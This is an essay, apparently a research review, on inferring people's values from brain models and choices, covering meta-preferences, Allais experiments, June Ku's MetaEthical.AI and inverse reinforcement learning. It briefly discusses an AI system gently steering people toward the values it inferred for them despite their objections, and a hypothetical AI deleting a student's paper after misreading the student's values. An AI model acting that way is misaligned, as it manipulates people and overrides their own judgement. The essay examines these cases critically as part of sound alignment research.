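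Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) argue that, with some added assumptions, choices alone can reveal both what people prefer and how they fail to get it, without any brain data. Take a man who is offered $10 if a fair coin lands heads or $11 if it lands tails, and who picks heads because the last five tosses were tails. If he cares only about money, his choice reveals a false belief about the coin, but it doesn't if he might simply enjoy betting on heads. Jamison, another economist, would use brain data alongside surveys to assess people's well-being, but does not expect them to determine "true utility", which he regards as subjective.

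Camerer proposes listing the cases in which choices are mistakes and, where possible, basing each judgement on the person's own choices. But those choices can conflict, as when a smoker goes to the cinema to avoid temptation and another time walks to a shop at midnight for cigarettes. A complete model of his brain could show which mode he was in each time. Bernheim and Rangel count only the first choice as evidence of what he wants, but someone could defend the second while accepting everything they say about dopamine.

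## Meta-preferences and self-judged mistakes as evidence

An economist has to decide whether the smoker's trip to the cinema or his midnight walk for cigarettes shows what he wants, but the smoker may already have an opinion. If he calls the walk a mistake, he is judging it by his own standard. A preference about one's own preferences or ways of deciding, such as "I wish I didn't want cigarettes", is a *meta-preference*. A person's meta-preferences presumably exist somewhere in the brain, so a complete causal model of the brain would include them. An analyst could then assume only that each person's own standards determine which of their choices are errors, and learn the rest from the model.

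### An agent that predicts its own prices

Armstrong wanted to call the random number's effect on his anchoring agent's prices an error, but had no principled reason to. In the self-modelling part of *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, he looks for one by having the agent predict its own later offers so that it can plan ahead. Its prediction leaves out the random number, so it expects to offer 40, then hears the number 80 and offers 50.

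The prediction is wrong about the agent's behaviour, but Armstrong suggests that it may be right about the agent's values. He proposes defining the agent's reward function as the one the agent believes it has. Under this definition, the agent values the object at 40, and the rest is bias. The definition is better justified than a rule chosen because it gives the expected answer, since it relies on the agent's own view of what it wants.

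But people can also be wrong about their values. Marge expected frog legs to disgust her, but she loved them. Her picture of herself left out this pleasure, just as the agent's picture of itself left out the number, but nobody would call her pleasure a bias.

Armstrong also considers an agent that can stop its future self from hearing the number, and does so only when it knows the number would sway it. He thinks it is very reasonable to call the number's effect a bias, because the agent opposes it. Similarly, a smoker might give his cigarettes to a friend before a party.

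This is better evidence than a failed prediction, because the agent has considered the influence and rejected it. Still, people sometimes block influences that we would count among their values. A man might cross the street to avoid a charity collector because he knows he would give her money if she spoke to him, yet his generosity isn't obviously a bias. The smoker might also turn off his phone on a bad evening so that his sister can't talk him out of smoking. He would then be taking precautions against his concern for his health, just as he takes precautions against his craving when he is calm.

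### Frankfurt's addicts and Watson's question

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the classic account of such conflicts in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). He imagined an unwilling addict who wants the drug but also wants not to take it, and wants the second desire to win. A willing addict has the same craving but is glad of it, and would try to renew it if it faded. A third addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires wins. All three take the drug, but only the unwilling addict takes it against his will, because he sides with the desire that loses. June Ku's procedure also uses higher-order utilities of this kind.

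Gary Watson replied in "Free Agency" (1975) that a desire about a desire is still a desire. Adding it to a conflict adds another competing desire without explaining why that one should have more authority than the others. If it needs the approval of a third-order desire, the third needs a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt had said that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire. Watson thought this was arbitrary, because a person who can commit to a second-order desire could equally commit to a first-order one. He instead distinguished what people merely desire from what they judge to be worth pursuing.

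Watson's objection matters in practice because the smoker can have second-order desires on both sides. He may wish on a calm morning that he didn't want cigarettes, and on a bad evening that he didn't worry so much about his health. An analyst who always sided with second-order desires would have to side with both wishes, even though they conflict.

A person's meta-preferences can also be worse than their first-order preferences. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes it is wrong to help Jim escape from slavery. He resolves to turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and reproaches himself for it. Most readers think his sympathy for Jim is the best thing about him, but an analyst who relied only on Huck's self-judgement would record it as an error.

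### Weighing preferences instead of ranking them

Armstrong later published a research agenda that gives meta-preferences influence without letting them always override other preferences. It aims to turn one person's preferences at one time into a single utility function that an AI system could safely act on.

The procedure starts with *partial preferences*. These are comparisons, within a person's mental models, between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. Each is weighted by its strength. Since nobody has all their preferences in mind at once, the procedure includes those a person would form in response to a single short question that doesn't put them in an unusual state of mind. Answers about extreme situations count for less, because ordinary concepts may become unclear. If plants turned out to be conscious, for example, people might no longer know what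 they meant by "plant".

The procedure then groups similar preferences, extends them to situations the person has never considered, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Armstrong expects this to produce compromises. For instance, an altruist with murderous urges might combine charity work with aggressive online games.

Meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they refer to. Each may refer only to preferences below it in an ordering, so none can endorse itself. A weak meta-preference need not override a strong preference. For example, a vague wish to meet some formal standard need not override a deep love for a particular person.

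Suppose the pleasure of smoking has a weight of 5 for the smoker and his health has a weight of 4. Without meta-preferences, the sum favours smoking. If his wish not to want cigarettes halves the weight of the pleasure to 2.5, the sum favours abstaining. If the wish reduces it by only a tenth, to 4.5, the sum still favours smoking.

This partly answers Watson, because the higher level no longer automatically overrides the lower one. It is still privileged, though, because the smoker's wish can change the weight of his pleasure but not the reverse. Somebody also has to decide how much a wish of a given strength changes a weight. For the smoker, the choice between reducing the weight of his pleasure by a half and by a tenth decides whether the cigarette is a mistake. Armstrong accepts that there are many ways to carry out the procedure and hopes that all of them would avoid disasters, even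 if their results differed. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he tries it on a simple agent with contradictory preferences, which suggested to him that there might be a cleaner way to combine them.

### Arguing with people about gambles

If people had settled views about their own mistakes, showing them a mistake should lead them to correct it. Economists have tested this with a puzzle that Maurice Allais put to the statistician Leonard Savage over lunch in Paris in 1952. We can describe it as a draw from 100 lottery tickets:

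| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. This broke his own theory's *sure-thing principle*, the rule that people should ignore outcomes that are the same whichever option they choose. Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12–100, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. On the other tickets, the choice between 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between 3 and 4, so anyone who prefers 1 to 2 should prefer 3 to 4. After laying the gambles out this way, Savage switched to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had corrected an error, though he still felt drawn to his first choice.

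Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) asked in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* what Savage's error was. He had not misread the gambles, reasoned badly or lost control of himself. His choices were inconsistent, but that doesn't show which one was wrong, because he could also have become consistent by switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

Dietrich and his co-authors attribute the change of mind to how the gambles were presented. Allais had described them by their probabilities, so that Gamble 3 was an 11% chance of $500,000 and Gamble 4 a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Those chances look almost the same, which makes the larger prize tempting. In the table, ticket 1 stands out as a chance of winning nothing. Savage approved of the table because his theory describes choices in that form, but other people may not. Even someone who switched might switch back after thinking about the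 probabilities again.

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether arguments would change other people's minds about these choices. As Dietrich and colleagues describe the experiment, 59% of the 29 participants initially chose as Savage had. That group read an argument for the sure-thing principle by a fictional Dr S, and the rest read a defence of Allais's pattern by a fictional Dr A. Everyone could then choose again. Most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A was slightly more persuasive.

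This was weak evidence because the test used only 29 people and imaginary money. But researchers later repeated it with 147 people and real payments and got a similar result. Of the 60 people who broke the principle at first, 32 followed it after reading the argument for it. Of the 87 who followed it at first, 33 broke it after reading the argument against it. The total number who broke it went from 60 to 61.

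The arguments did reduce one kind of violation. Some people had chosen the riskier gamble in the first pair and the safer one in the second, a pattern that nobody has defended. Sixteen of them switched to following the principle, while only two people moved the other way. People seem to readily correct choices they have no reason to defend. When each side has a good argument, their verdict depends on which one they have just read.

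### Choosing principles and then breaking them

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 people, mostly students, which of six principles they wanted to follow. One was transitivity, which requires anyone who picks A over B and B over C to pick A over C. For each principle, participants could let it determine a choice for them or make the choice themselves. They then chose between gambles in 33 problems, many of which the researchers had selected because people tend to break the principles in them. Finally, they saw each of their inconsistencies and could change their gambles, drop the principle, do both, or do nothing. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

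About 85% of participants adopted each principle. Only about 10% adopted the opposite rules, such as picking C over A after picking A over B and B over C, so they weren't just accepting any rule they were offered. Yet participants who adopted a principle broke it at least as often as those who didn't adopt it, 30% of the time compared with 24%.

Participants changed their gambles to fit the principle in 47% of the 468 violations, dropped the principle in 13%, and left the inconsistency as it was in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half the violations were mistakes by the participants' own standards. They assume that later choices show people's preferences better because people know more by then. That is reasonable, but people may also be more tired. In a version where turning down a rule cost $1, participants left 33% of inconsistencies alone at the first opportunity and 65% at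 the last.

The average also hides large differences between the principles:

| Principle | Changed gambles to fit | Dropped the principle | Left the inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way each time | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Dominance requires people to choose a gamble if it offers a better chance of beating every prize level. More participants adopted this principle (90%) than any other, but they corrected violations of it least often. Under independence, mixing the same third gamble into two options should not change which one a person chooses, and the Allais choices violate this principle.

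Nielsen and Rehbeck then tested independence online with 500 people. People who had adopted independence changed their gambles to fit it in 31% of violations, and people who had adopted the opposite rule changed theirs to fit that rule at the same rate. For independence, then, a willingness to revise is weak evidence that the revised choice is better by the person's own standards. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online participants may have paid less attention. But low scorers on a reasoning test changed their gambles more often than they dropped independence (36% against 17%), while high scorers did each about equally often, so some revisions may reflect deference to a rule.

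Differences in method might partly explain why these results differ from those of Slovic and Tversky. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes experiments that present principles in the abstract from those that confront people directly. A principle can look more attractive before people see what it requires. Similarly, the smoker may endorse "health comes first" in the abstract but reject much of what follows from it.

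### Noise and blind spots

People can answer even a simple question differently depending on what they were asked before it. In 1997 Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Among people asked about Clinton first, 50% said yes for Clinton and 68% for Gore. Among those asked about Gore first, the figures were 57% and 60%. The gap between the two men was 18 points in one order and 3 in the other.

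Asking the smoker whether he enjoys smoking before asking whether he regrets it might have a similar effect. Armstrong worries that a questioner can create new preferences, so his agenda uses short, single questions. A complete model of the smoker's brain could predict his answer to every question in every order, but somebody would still have to decide which answers to believe.

The same problem arises when people's judgments change over time. One reader of *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* imagined a philosopher who uses heroin and keeps changing her mind about whether it satisfies her real preferences, although the experience of taking it stays the same. She might change her mind after introspection, an argument or seeing a brain scan, and she can never be sure that her latest judgment is final.

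People also overlook their own biases. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found in 2002 that people rated themselves as less prone to a list of common biases than the average American. Biases that people overlook can go unopposed, just as Armstrong's agent doesn't block the number unless it knows about the effect. An analyst who counted only the influences a person opposes as errors would therefore mistake unnoticed biases for values. Treating every influence missing from a person's self-model as an error would catch those biases, but it would also include Marge's pleasure in frog legs.

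### Approval trained by reward

On Byrnes's account, the brain produces approval in much the same way as it produces desire, so his hunger striker's approval of only one of his two motives may not be evidence separate from the innate drives behind both. The brain attaches one value to the thought of smoking and another to the thought of being someone who wants to smoke. The desire feels like the person's own when both values are positive, and feels foreign when only the first is.

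Reward shapes both values. Byrnes gives a large role to social drives, such as the wish to be admired by people one admires. Suppose the smoker took up cigarettes at 16 to fit in, and both wanted cigarettes and liked being a smoker. At 45 his friends disapprove of smoking, and he wishes he didn't want to smoke. His craving may be no different, but his approval of it has changed along with the company he keeps.

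His wish to quit may still be his own, since every motive has some cause and people learn good standards from their friends as well as bad ones. But if Byrnes is right, the same kind of learning produced both approval and the other desires, so approval is not a neutral standard for judging them. Watson's question then applies to the brain as well. An analyst who finds learned values for both cigarettes and being a non-smoker still needs a reason to give the second priority.

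### Recognising a meta-preference

All of this assumes that an analyst can tell which brain states are meta-preferences. Suppose an analyst finds that the anchoring agent stores a price of 40, which leaves out the anchor's effect. This could be the agent's prediction of its own offer or its estimate of what a typical buyer would pay. The causal model helps distinguish the two. If the agent uses the figure to plan its spending and revises it when its offers turn out differently, the figure is probably a prediction about itself. Armstrong suggests identifying what mental symbols mean in roughly this way, by checking which internal variables predict which facts about the outside world. He also warns that an analyst who is free to choose very complicated variables can make them fit almost anything. The same problem arises in matching algorithms to networks.

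Approval is harder to identify than prediction. In Armstrong's agenda, a meta-preference changes the weights of other preferences, but so do many other things. Tiredness or a glass of wine may lower the weight the smoker gives his health, and his resolution to quit may raise it. A causal model would show that all three change the same weight. To count only the resolution as a meta-preference, the analyst needs a rule, such as requiring the state to be *about* the preference it changes. Even that rule would also count his wish, on a bad evening, to worry less about his health.

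The sign problem returns here. The agent that blocks the number seems to oppose its influence, but on the reversed account the agent wants to be swayed by the number and defeats itself by blocking it. The premise about the meaning of "want" that settled the sign for ordinary wants would probably settle it here too. But that premise is about how the agent plans, and self-judgement was supposed to replace premises of that kind.

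Even if brain experiments show that the smoker is sincere when he talks about quitting, he may be equally sincere at midnight when he says he regrets nothing. His friends still wouldn't know which statement to act on.

Armstrong accepts much of this. In reply to the reader who described the philosopher, he wrote that whether a drive is a value or a bias is indeterminate in principle, though people can make good judgements in practice. In his agenda, he also writes that treating comparisons in mental models as preferences is a normative assumption, and that nothing in the universe requires anyone to make it. This is a weaker assumption than a list of what is good for people, because it leaves the content to each person. But the analyst still has to choose which moments, questions and states of mind count, and how much.

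People might also reject an AI system's account of their true preferences. Armstrong expected that they would often reply that no machine could tell them that, and would insist on something subtly different. He suggested that if the system's utility function for a person seemed safe, we might want the system to steer that person gently towards it. A reader asked why the system shouldn't instead revise the function when the person objects. If people's own judgement determines what their values are, an objection is evidence that the function is wrong. Steering the person towards the function anyway treats the objection as an error, by a standard the person has just rejected.

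## June Ku's specification of values from a brain model

Under Armstrong's agenda, someone has to decide which moments and states of mind count as evidence of a person's values. June Ku has tried to write rules that make these decisions for everyone, in enough detail for a computer to follow. Ku's project, MetaEthical.AI, is a program that takes causal models of people's brains and works out their values. Ku wrote it in setlX, a programming language based on set theory. Nobody could run it on a real brain because it assumes unlimited computing power, but it is explicit enough that readers can see where its assumptions enter.

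Ku gave an overview in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019). An analyst who followed it would:

1. Start with causal models of the world and of the adult human brains in it.
2. Find the decision algorithm that best describes each brain, including the person's standards for choosing what to value.
3. Simulate the ways each person might go on from here, and combine the values they would end up with.
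4. Translate those values from the person's own mental terms into the events in the world that the terms refer to.
5. Combine everyone's values into one goal for an AI system.

The last step is about weighing people against one another, and the others are about what each person values.

### Choosing the decision algorithm

A candidate algorithm must contain things like credences (degrees of belief) and preferences, and its steps must map consistently onto the brain's states. Many algorithms could pass that test, as small neural networks show, so Ku adds four criteria:

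- **Compression.** The brain's *causal transition function* is the rule that gives its next state from its present one. A good algorithm makes this rule much shorter to write down.
- **Coherence.** The person's credences should obey the laws of probability and fit the person's own picture of what causes what. If the smoker believes that cigarettes cause cancer, he should think cancer more likely if he smokes.
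- **Instrumental rationality.** The person's choices should serve their utilities, given their beliefs.
- **Ambition.** The algorithm should explain as much as possible.

Without ambition, an analyst could describe the smoker's choice of brand, dismiss the rest of his life as noise, and find him perfectly rational. But ambition also conflicts with rationality, because an account of his whole life has to include his worst decisions.

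The analyst also has to work out what the algorithm's symbols mean. In Ku's theory, the simplest systems refer only to their own sensations, and more sophisticated ones refer to the outside world by reasoning about the causes of those sensations. Suppose a mother finds it rewarding to think that her daughter is happy at a distant school. If she wants only cheerful letters, a forged one would satisfy her. If she would telephone to check a letter that looked odd, and would be upset to learn it was forged, her desire is better described as being about the daughter who writes the letters. A causal model would help the analyst distinguish these cases because it would show how she would react to a forgery even if she never received one.

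### Standards and possible futures

A first-order utility function scores outcomes, such as smoking tonight, while a *higher-order utility function* scores decisions about what to value or how to decide, such as counting next year's health as much as this year's. Ku defines a person's rational utility function as the one their decision algorithm would reach if it made better higher-order decisions, without "unrelated distortions of value".

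Ku first tried to read these standards out of the brain and apply them directly, but concluded that brains are too messy for this. The revised procedure simulates all of a person's possible *continuations*, meaning the ways the person might go on from the present. It then combines their utility functions with a social welfare function, a rule for turning many sets of preferences into one, as a voting system does. Three things determine how much say each continuation gets:

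- how well its decisions about values satisfy the person's own higher-order standards
- *agential identity*, which is how far it has avoided unrelated distortions and is still recognisably the same agent
- how likely it is.

An example with invented figures shows how this might work for the smoker. The weight is the product of the first three figures.

| Continuation | Meets his standards | Agential identity | Likelihood | Weight | What he ends up wanting |
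|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He learns more about the harm and thinks it over | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.216 | To abstain |
| He carries on without giving it much thought | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.180 | To smoke |
| He makes friends who smoke and wants to be like them | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.008 | To smoke |

Abstaining scores 0.216 and smoking scores 0.188. If we give his standards less weight by taking the square root of the first column before multiplying, smoking scores higher, 0.341 to 0.241. So an analyst who agreed with Ku about everything else would still need to know how much each factor counts.

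### The useless accounts again

The criteria for choosing an algorithm have to exclude the degenerate pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be about as simple as any account of a person's behavior. Instrumental rationality alone excludes only the anti-greedy account, in which the smoker chooses the worst option every time. The other two make everything he does perfectly rational. The greedy account rewards him for whatever he does, and the indifferent account scores every act zero, so no act is better than any other.

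Matching the brain's causal process doesn't exclude them either if the match can be coarse. The greedy account can treat the whole brain as one step that turns a situation into an act, and that step always gives the correct result.

Compression does better if it covers everything that happens inside the brain. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku asked for the algorithm that best compresses the brain's behavior. If "behavior" means only what the person does, the degenerate pairs score well. In the later overview, the algorithm must compress the brain's causal transition function, which includes its internal processes. Suppose a full list of the smoker's brain transitions takes a million bits. The sensible account might take 50,000 bits and leave 150,000 bits of detail to list separately, for a total of 200,000. The greedy account might also take 50,000 bits, but because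 it covers only his acts, it could leave 900,000 bits of detail, for a total of 950,000.

An analyst could revise the greedy account to include the same forecasts, cravings and discounting as the sensible account, but define the smoker's utility as the final total score. This *total account* matches the brain just as closely as the sensible account and compresses it about as well. It also makes the smoker more rational, because he always chooses the act with the highest total. The criterion meant to keep interpretations reasonable therefore favors the view that he never makes a mistake.

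Ku's best defense is that instrumental rationality also covers the higher-order utilities. If the smoker has a standard that rejects his craving, on the total account he keeps failing to make his values match that standard. On the sensible account his values meet the standard, but he keeps failing to act on them. He is irrational on both accounts, and the criteria have to determine which failure is worse. If he has no standard that bears on craving, nothing counts against the total account.

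The rationality criterion settles the problem of opposite values. The reversed account of the smoker matches his brain exactly and is about as short as the sensible one, but Ku's procedure rejects it because it makes him irrational wherever the sensible account makes him rational. This improves on choosing the shortest account, but it relies on the assumption that people mostly pursue what they want, which the causal model doesn't supply.

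### Scoring the anchoring agent

Armstrong's anchoring agent is simple enough to score. It values an object at 40 but offers 50 after hearing the number 80. On the error reading, it wants to offer 40 and the number misleads it. On the taste reading, it also likes offering prices close to the number. The following utility function, in which n is the number it has heard, makes the taste reading exact:

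U(price) = −¾(price − 40)² − ¼(price − n)²

After the agent hears 80, an offer of 40 has a utility of −400 and an offer of 50 has a utility of −300, the highest possible. The agent's offer also has the highest possible utility after every other number, so on this reading the agent always does what is best for it. On the error reading, its offers miss the price it wants by about 6.5 on average, if every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely.

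Both readings describe the same wiring and take about the same space to write down, so the choice depends on which one makes the person more rational. That is the taste reading, but *Three anchorings* points out that hardly anyone believes it.

More facts about the agent might change the result. Suppose it resells some of the objects and loses money on them, because the number also raised its estimate of what other buyers would pay. A taste for certain prices would not explain the bad estimate, so the taste reading would need an extra clause and would compress the brain less well. Or suppose the agent pays to avoid hearing the number. That makes sense if it regards the number as an interference, but not if it enjoys following it. Here are invented scores out of 10 for an agent that pays to avoid the number:

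| Criterion | Error reading | Taste reading |
|---|---|---|
| Causal match and compression | 6 | 6 |
| First-order rationality | 7 | 10 |
| Higher-order rationality | 9 | 4 |
| Total with equal weights | 22 | 20 |
| Total if first-order rationality counts double | 29 | 30 |

The agent's brain is the same in both totals. We could choose weights that make the number's effect an error, since nearly everyone agrees that it is one, and apply them to other cases. This is a reasonable way to calibrate a procedure, but it relies on our judgement about what counts as a mistake. In addition, several sets of weights would make the number's effect an error but give different answers about the smoker.

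### How to tell a distortion from a value

One reader of Ku's overview asked how the procedure could tell a distortion from a value, since the same thing may count as a bias for one person and a taste for another. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. Ku expected noise, biases and mere associations to be examples, but they are not part of the definition.

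This answer is clear and avoids a fixed list of biases. It also has a surprising consequence for Marge, who thought frog legs were disgusting until she tried them. Tasting them changed what she values without her consulting any standard. By Ku's definition, her new pleasure is a distortion unless she has a standard that approves of it, such as "let experience teach me what I enjoy". Most people probably have a standard like that. But the smoker may have it too, and it would then approve of his enjoyment of cigarettes, which he also learned from experience.

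The reader also objected that distortions are much of what makes people different, so removing them might leave everyone with the same ideal values. Ku replied that few if any norms apply to all agents. Ku expected people to share many standards because of their common evolution, but to differ in others because of their upbringing and surroundings. Even a shared standard could give people different values if, like "develop the talents you have", it took each person's present state into account.

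Ku's procedure doesn't specify what people's standards are, but Ku suspects that they amount to some form of *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. This would help with the case of Huckleberry Finn, because his judgement that Jim has been good to him would also count as evidence, and it could lead him to give up the principle that he ought to turn Jim in. Whether he would give it up depends on how his brain works, which a causal model could show.

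Another worry was that people's moral views depend heavily on whose approval they are seeking. Ku agreed that approval-seeking influences these views, but said the procedure avoids this by following only correct reasoning from a person's standards. In Ku's view, conscious desires and first-order opinions matter little unless those standards endorse them. Standards therefore have much more authority in Ku's procedure than in Armstrong's agenda.

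Ku contrasted this approach with a proposal by Christiano that would work out a person's values by simulating the whole person as they reflect. Ku feared that the simulated person might stagnate, go subtly insane in such strange circumstances, or become someone else, and thought it cleaner to extrapolate only the person's reasoning about values. But Ku's procedure also simulates people's futures, because their reasoning is hard to separate from the rest of a messy brain. It therefore faces the same dangers, and has to rely on its weight on agential identity to address them.

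### Where choices enter

A different reader doubted that anyone knew how to compute a step such as finding the values of a person's rational self. Ku replied that the only uncomputable part was Kolmogorov complexity, which a finite approximation could replace, and that the rest was computable in principle, though absurdly slow. That seems a fair answer to the reader's question, but a computer can also carry out an arbitrary rule. The procedure involves at least nine choices that a causal model does not make:

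| Choice | Arbitrary or defended? |
|---|---|
| Which maps from brain states to an algorithm's steps to allow | Defended. Ku relies on Chalmers's work on implementation, though his conditions allow more than one algorithm. |
| Which language to use when measuring compression | Arbitrary, but it matters only when two accounts are almost equally short. |
| Favoring accounts that make people coherent and rational | Defended. Ku holds that a brain state has to play the right role to be a belief or a desire. |
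| How to weigh the criteria against one another | Arbitrary, except where agreed cases limit the options. |
| Letting higher-order standards decide what a person values | Defended, since people appeal to these standards when they reflect. Watson would ask why that gives them authority. |
| What counts as a distortion | Defended, for anyone who accepts the authority of higher-order standards. |
| How much weight to give agential identity | Defended in its purpose, which is to avoid finding a stranger's values. The amount is arbitrary. |
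| Giving likelier continuations more say | Defensible, because bizarre futures could otherwise swamp ordinary ones. But if the smoker's friends smoke, futures in which he smokes are likelier, so his surroundings help to determine his values. |
| Which rule combines the continuations | Largely arbitrary, since many voting rules are reasonable and they can disagree. |

The criterion of rationality also depends on a theory of what rationality is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* disputes the common assumption that being rational means maximizing expected utility. People who make Allais's choices after careful thought are irrational by that standard, so if Ku adopted it, the procedure would favor accounts in which these people had made a mistake. Ku may not need to adopt it. A reader pointed out that a ranking of outcomes doesn't show whether a person would prefer the middle outcome for certain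 or an even chance of the best or the worst, and Ku agreed that the procedure should rank gambles as well. A ranking of gambles can include Allais's choices, so the procedure could treat them as a preference, but someone still has to decide whether to allow such rankings.

*Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025) warns against relying on any one theory about the nature of values in a high-stakes system. As a cryptography intern, its author quickly broke a random number generator that a confident colleague had designed. The author argues that philosophical theories invite the same overconfidence, but nobody can refute them as cleanly. Ku has some sympathy with the worry that such a system might be brittle, and suggests checking whether the theory in the program matches what people mean by "ought". That would catch some mistakes, but the check would need a theory of what words mean,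 and if it used Ku's, an error in that theory could go unnoticed.

The reader who asked about gambles also pointed out that the rule for combining continuations can give different answers depending on whether an analyst lists two outcomes separately or as one, even if everyone regards them as equivalent. Suppose the smoker has seven continuations with equal weight. Five of them most want to go on smoking, would next prefer to quit, and like cutting down least. The other two most want to quit, would next prefer to cut down, and like smoking as before least. A simple voting rule gives an outcome one point each time a continuation ranks another outcome below it. Smoking gets 10 points and quitting gets 9, so smoking wins. Now suppose the analyst lists "cut down to mornings" and "cut down to evenings" separately, although none of the continuations cares which it is. Smoking gets 15 points and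 quitting gets 16, so quitting wins. Ku replied that the first version of the specification takes such divisions as given, perhaps by an oracle or by the AI system's own model of the world.

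## The normative assumptions that close the gap

Ku's procedure separates values from errors mainly by favouring accounts that portray people as rational. Other researchers have used other premises, each of which requires the analyst to assume something the evidence doesn't show.

| Premise | What it settles | What the analyst has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| People are nearly rational | Whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it | Regular mistakes count as wants |
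| People have certain listed biases | How strong each listed bias is | Mistakes missing from the list count as wants |
| The analyst knows what people want on some tasks | What mistakes they make on those tasks | They make the same mistakes elsewhere |
| An input with no bearing on a judgement is noise | Cases like the random number and the price | Somebody's opinion about what has a bearing |
| People's ordinary way of reading one another is right | Most everyday cases | A standard that nobody can write down and that varies between people |

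### Nearly rational people

Most algorithms that infer rewards from behaviour assume that people choose better actions more often. In the usual formula, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value to the person and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose abstaining is worth 6 to the smoker and smoking is worth 5. If β is 1, he abstains on 73% of evenings and smokes on 27%. If β is 0, he chooses at random.

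This premise excludes the account with opposite values, because under that account he does the worse thing on most evenings. It doesn't exclude the greedy account. If an analyst sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often he takes it, here −0.31 for abstaining and −1.31 for smoking, the formula reproduces his behaviour exactly. The same method works for any behaviour that varies.

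It is also unclear whether the 27% reflect what the smoker wanted or his mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and computer scientists arrived at closely related models with the same formula. The economists assume that people always choose what is best for them, but that an observer can't see everything that affects their choice. On that reading, the smoker wanted each of those cigarettes. If the randomness instead comes from imperfect planning, they were mistakes. His choices can't show which reading is right, because both predict the same percentages.

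The premise works well where people know what they are doing. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers inferred what travellers want from a route using 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The premise works badly where people make the same mistake repeatedly. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An analyst who allows only for random error might conclude that the student likes losing sleep and missing deadlines.

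The analyst also has to choose β. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods need the designer to set it, and that a wrong value can bias the result. Getting β wrong by the same factor everywhere does little harm, since doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward. But β may change with the person's state. Suppose the smoker abstains on 73% of evenings when rested and smokes on 73% when exhausted. If β is 1 in both states, his two preferences are equally strong. If exhaustion reduces β to 0.25, his preference for smoking when exhausted is four times as strong as his preference for abstaining when rested.

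*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a looser version of the premise, in which people can be slightly mistaken about their goal as long as they behave as if they had a reward function close to their real one. An agent that optimizes the learned rewards then does about as well in new environments as the person would. This is useful for a robot that has to copy a competent worker, but the smoker's friends want to help him do better than he does on his own.

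Some decisions look like mistakes only because the record is incomplete. A doctor may choose a treatment because of something she noticed about the patient but didn't write down. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make such decisions optimal. A causal model of the doctor's brain would do better, because it would show what she had noticed.

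### Biases from a list

An analyst who knows which biases people have can correct for them, and a known bias can even make people's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone who could go for either of two prizes but would risk falling into a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever the prizes are worth, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the prize they value more, which reveals their preference.

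A wrong list of biases can lead the analyst to infer the wrong values. If the analyst had listed only hyperbolic discounting, the best explanation of the student's missed deadline might be that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues point out that an AI system that believed this might delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

Even a listed bias can be hard to measure. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies people who play down bad news about an option they already believe in. It proves that observation alone can't identify this bias, but that a series of trials in which the experimenter withholds all reward can. Such trials can't identify some biases that stay the same whatever the person believes.

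### An attempt to learn biases from data

Shah and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could learn how people err instead of relying on a list of errors. They used simulated agents that moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had a reward or penalty. Some agents planned perfectly, while others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Adding a noisy version of each made twelve kinds of agent. A neural network served as the planner.

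If the planner can be anything, any rewards can fit the agent's behavior. The researchers therefore tried two assumptions. In one version, they gave the algorithm the rewards on 7,000 maps. It learned the agent's planner from those maps and used it to infer the rewards on 1,000 others. In the other version, the algorithm had no rewards to learn from, so it started with a planner trained to imitate a perfect agent and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The researchers scored each method by the reward someone would collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum.

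| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assume the agent is nearly rational, with random errors | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from maps with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

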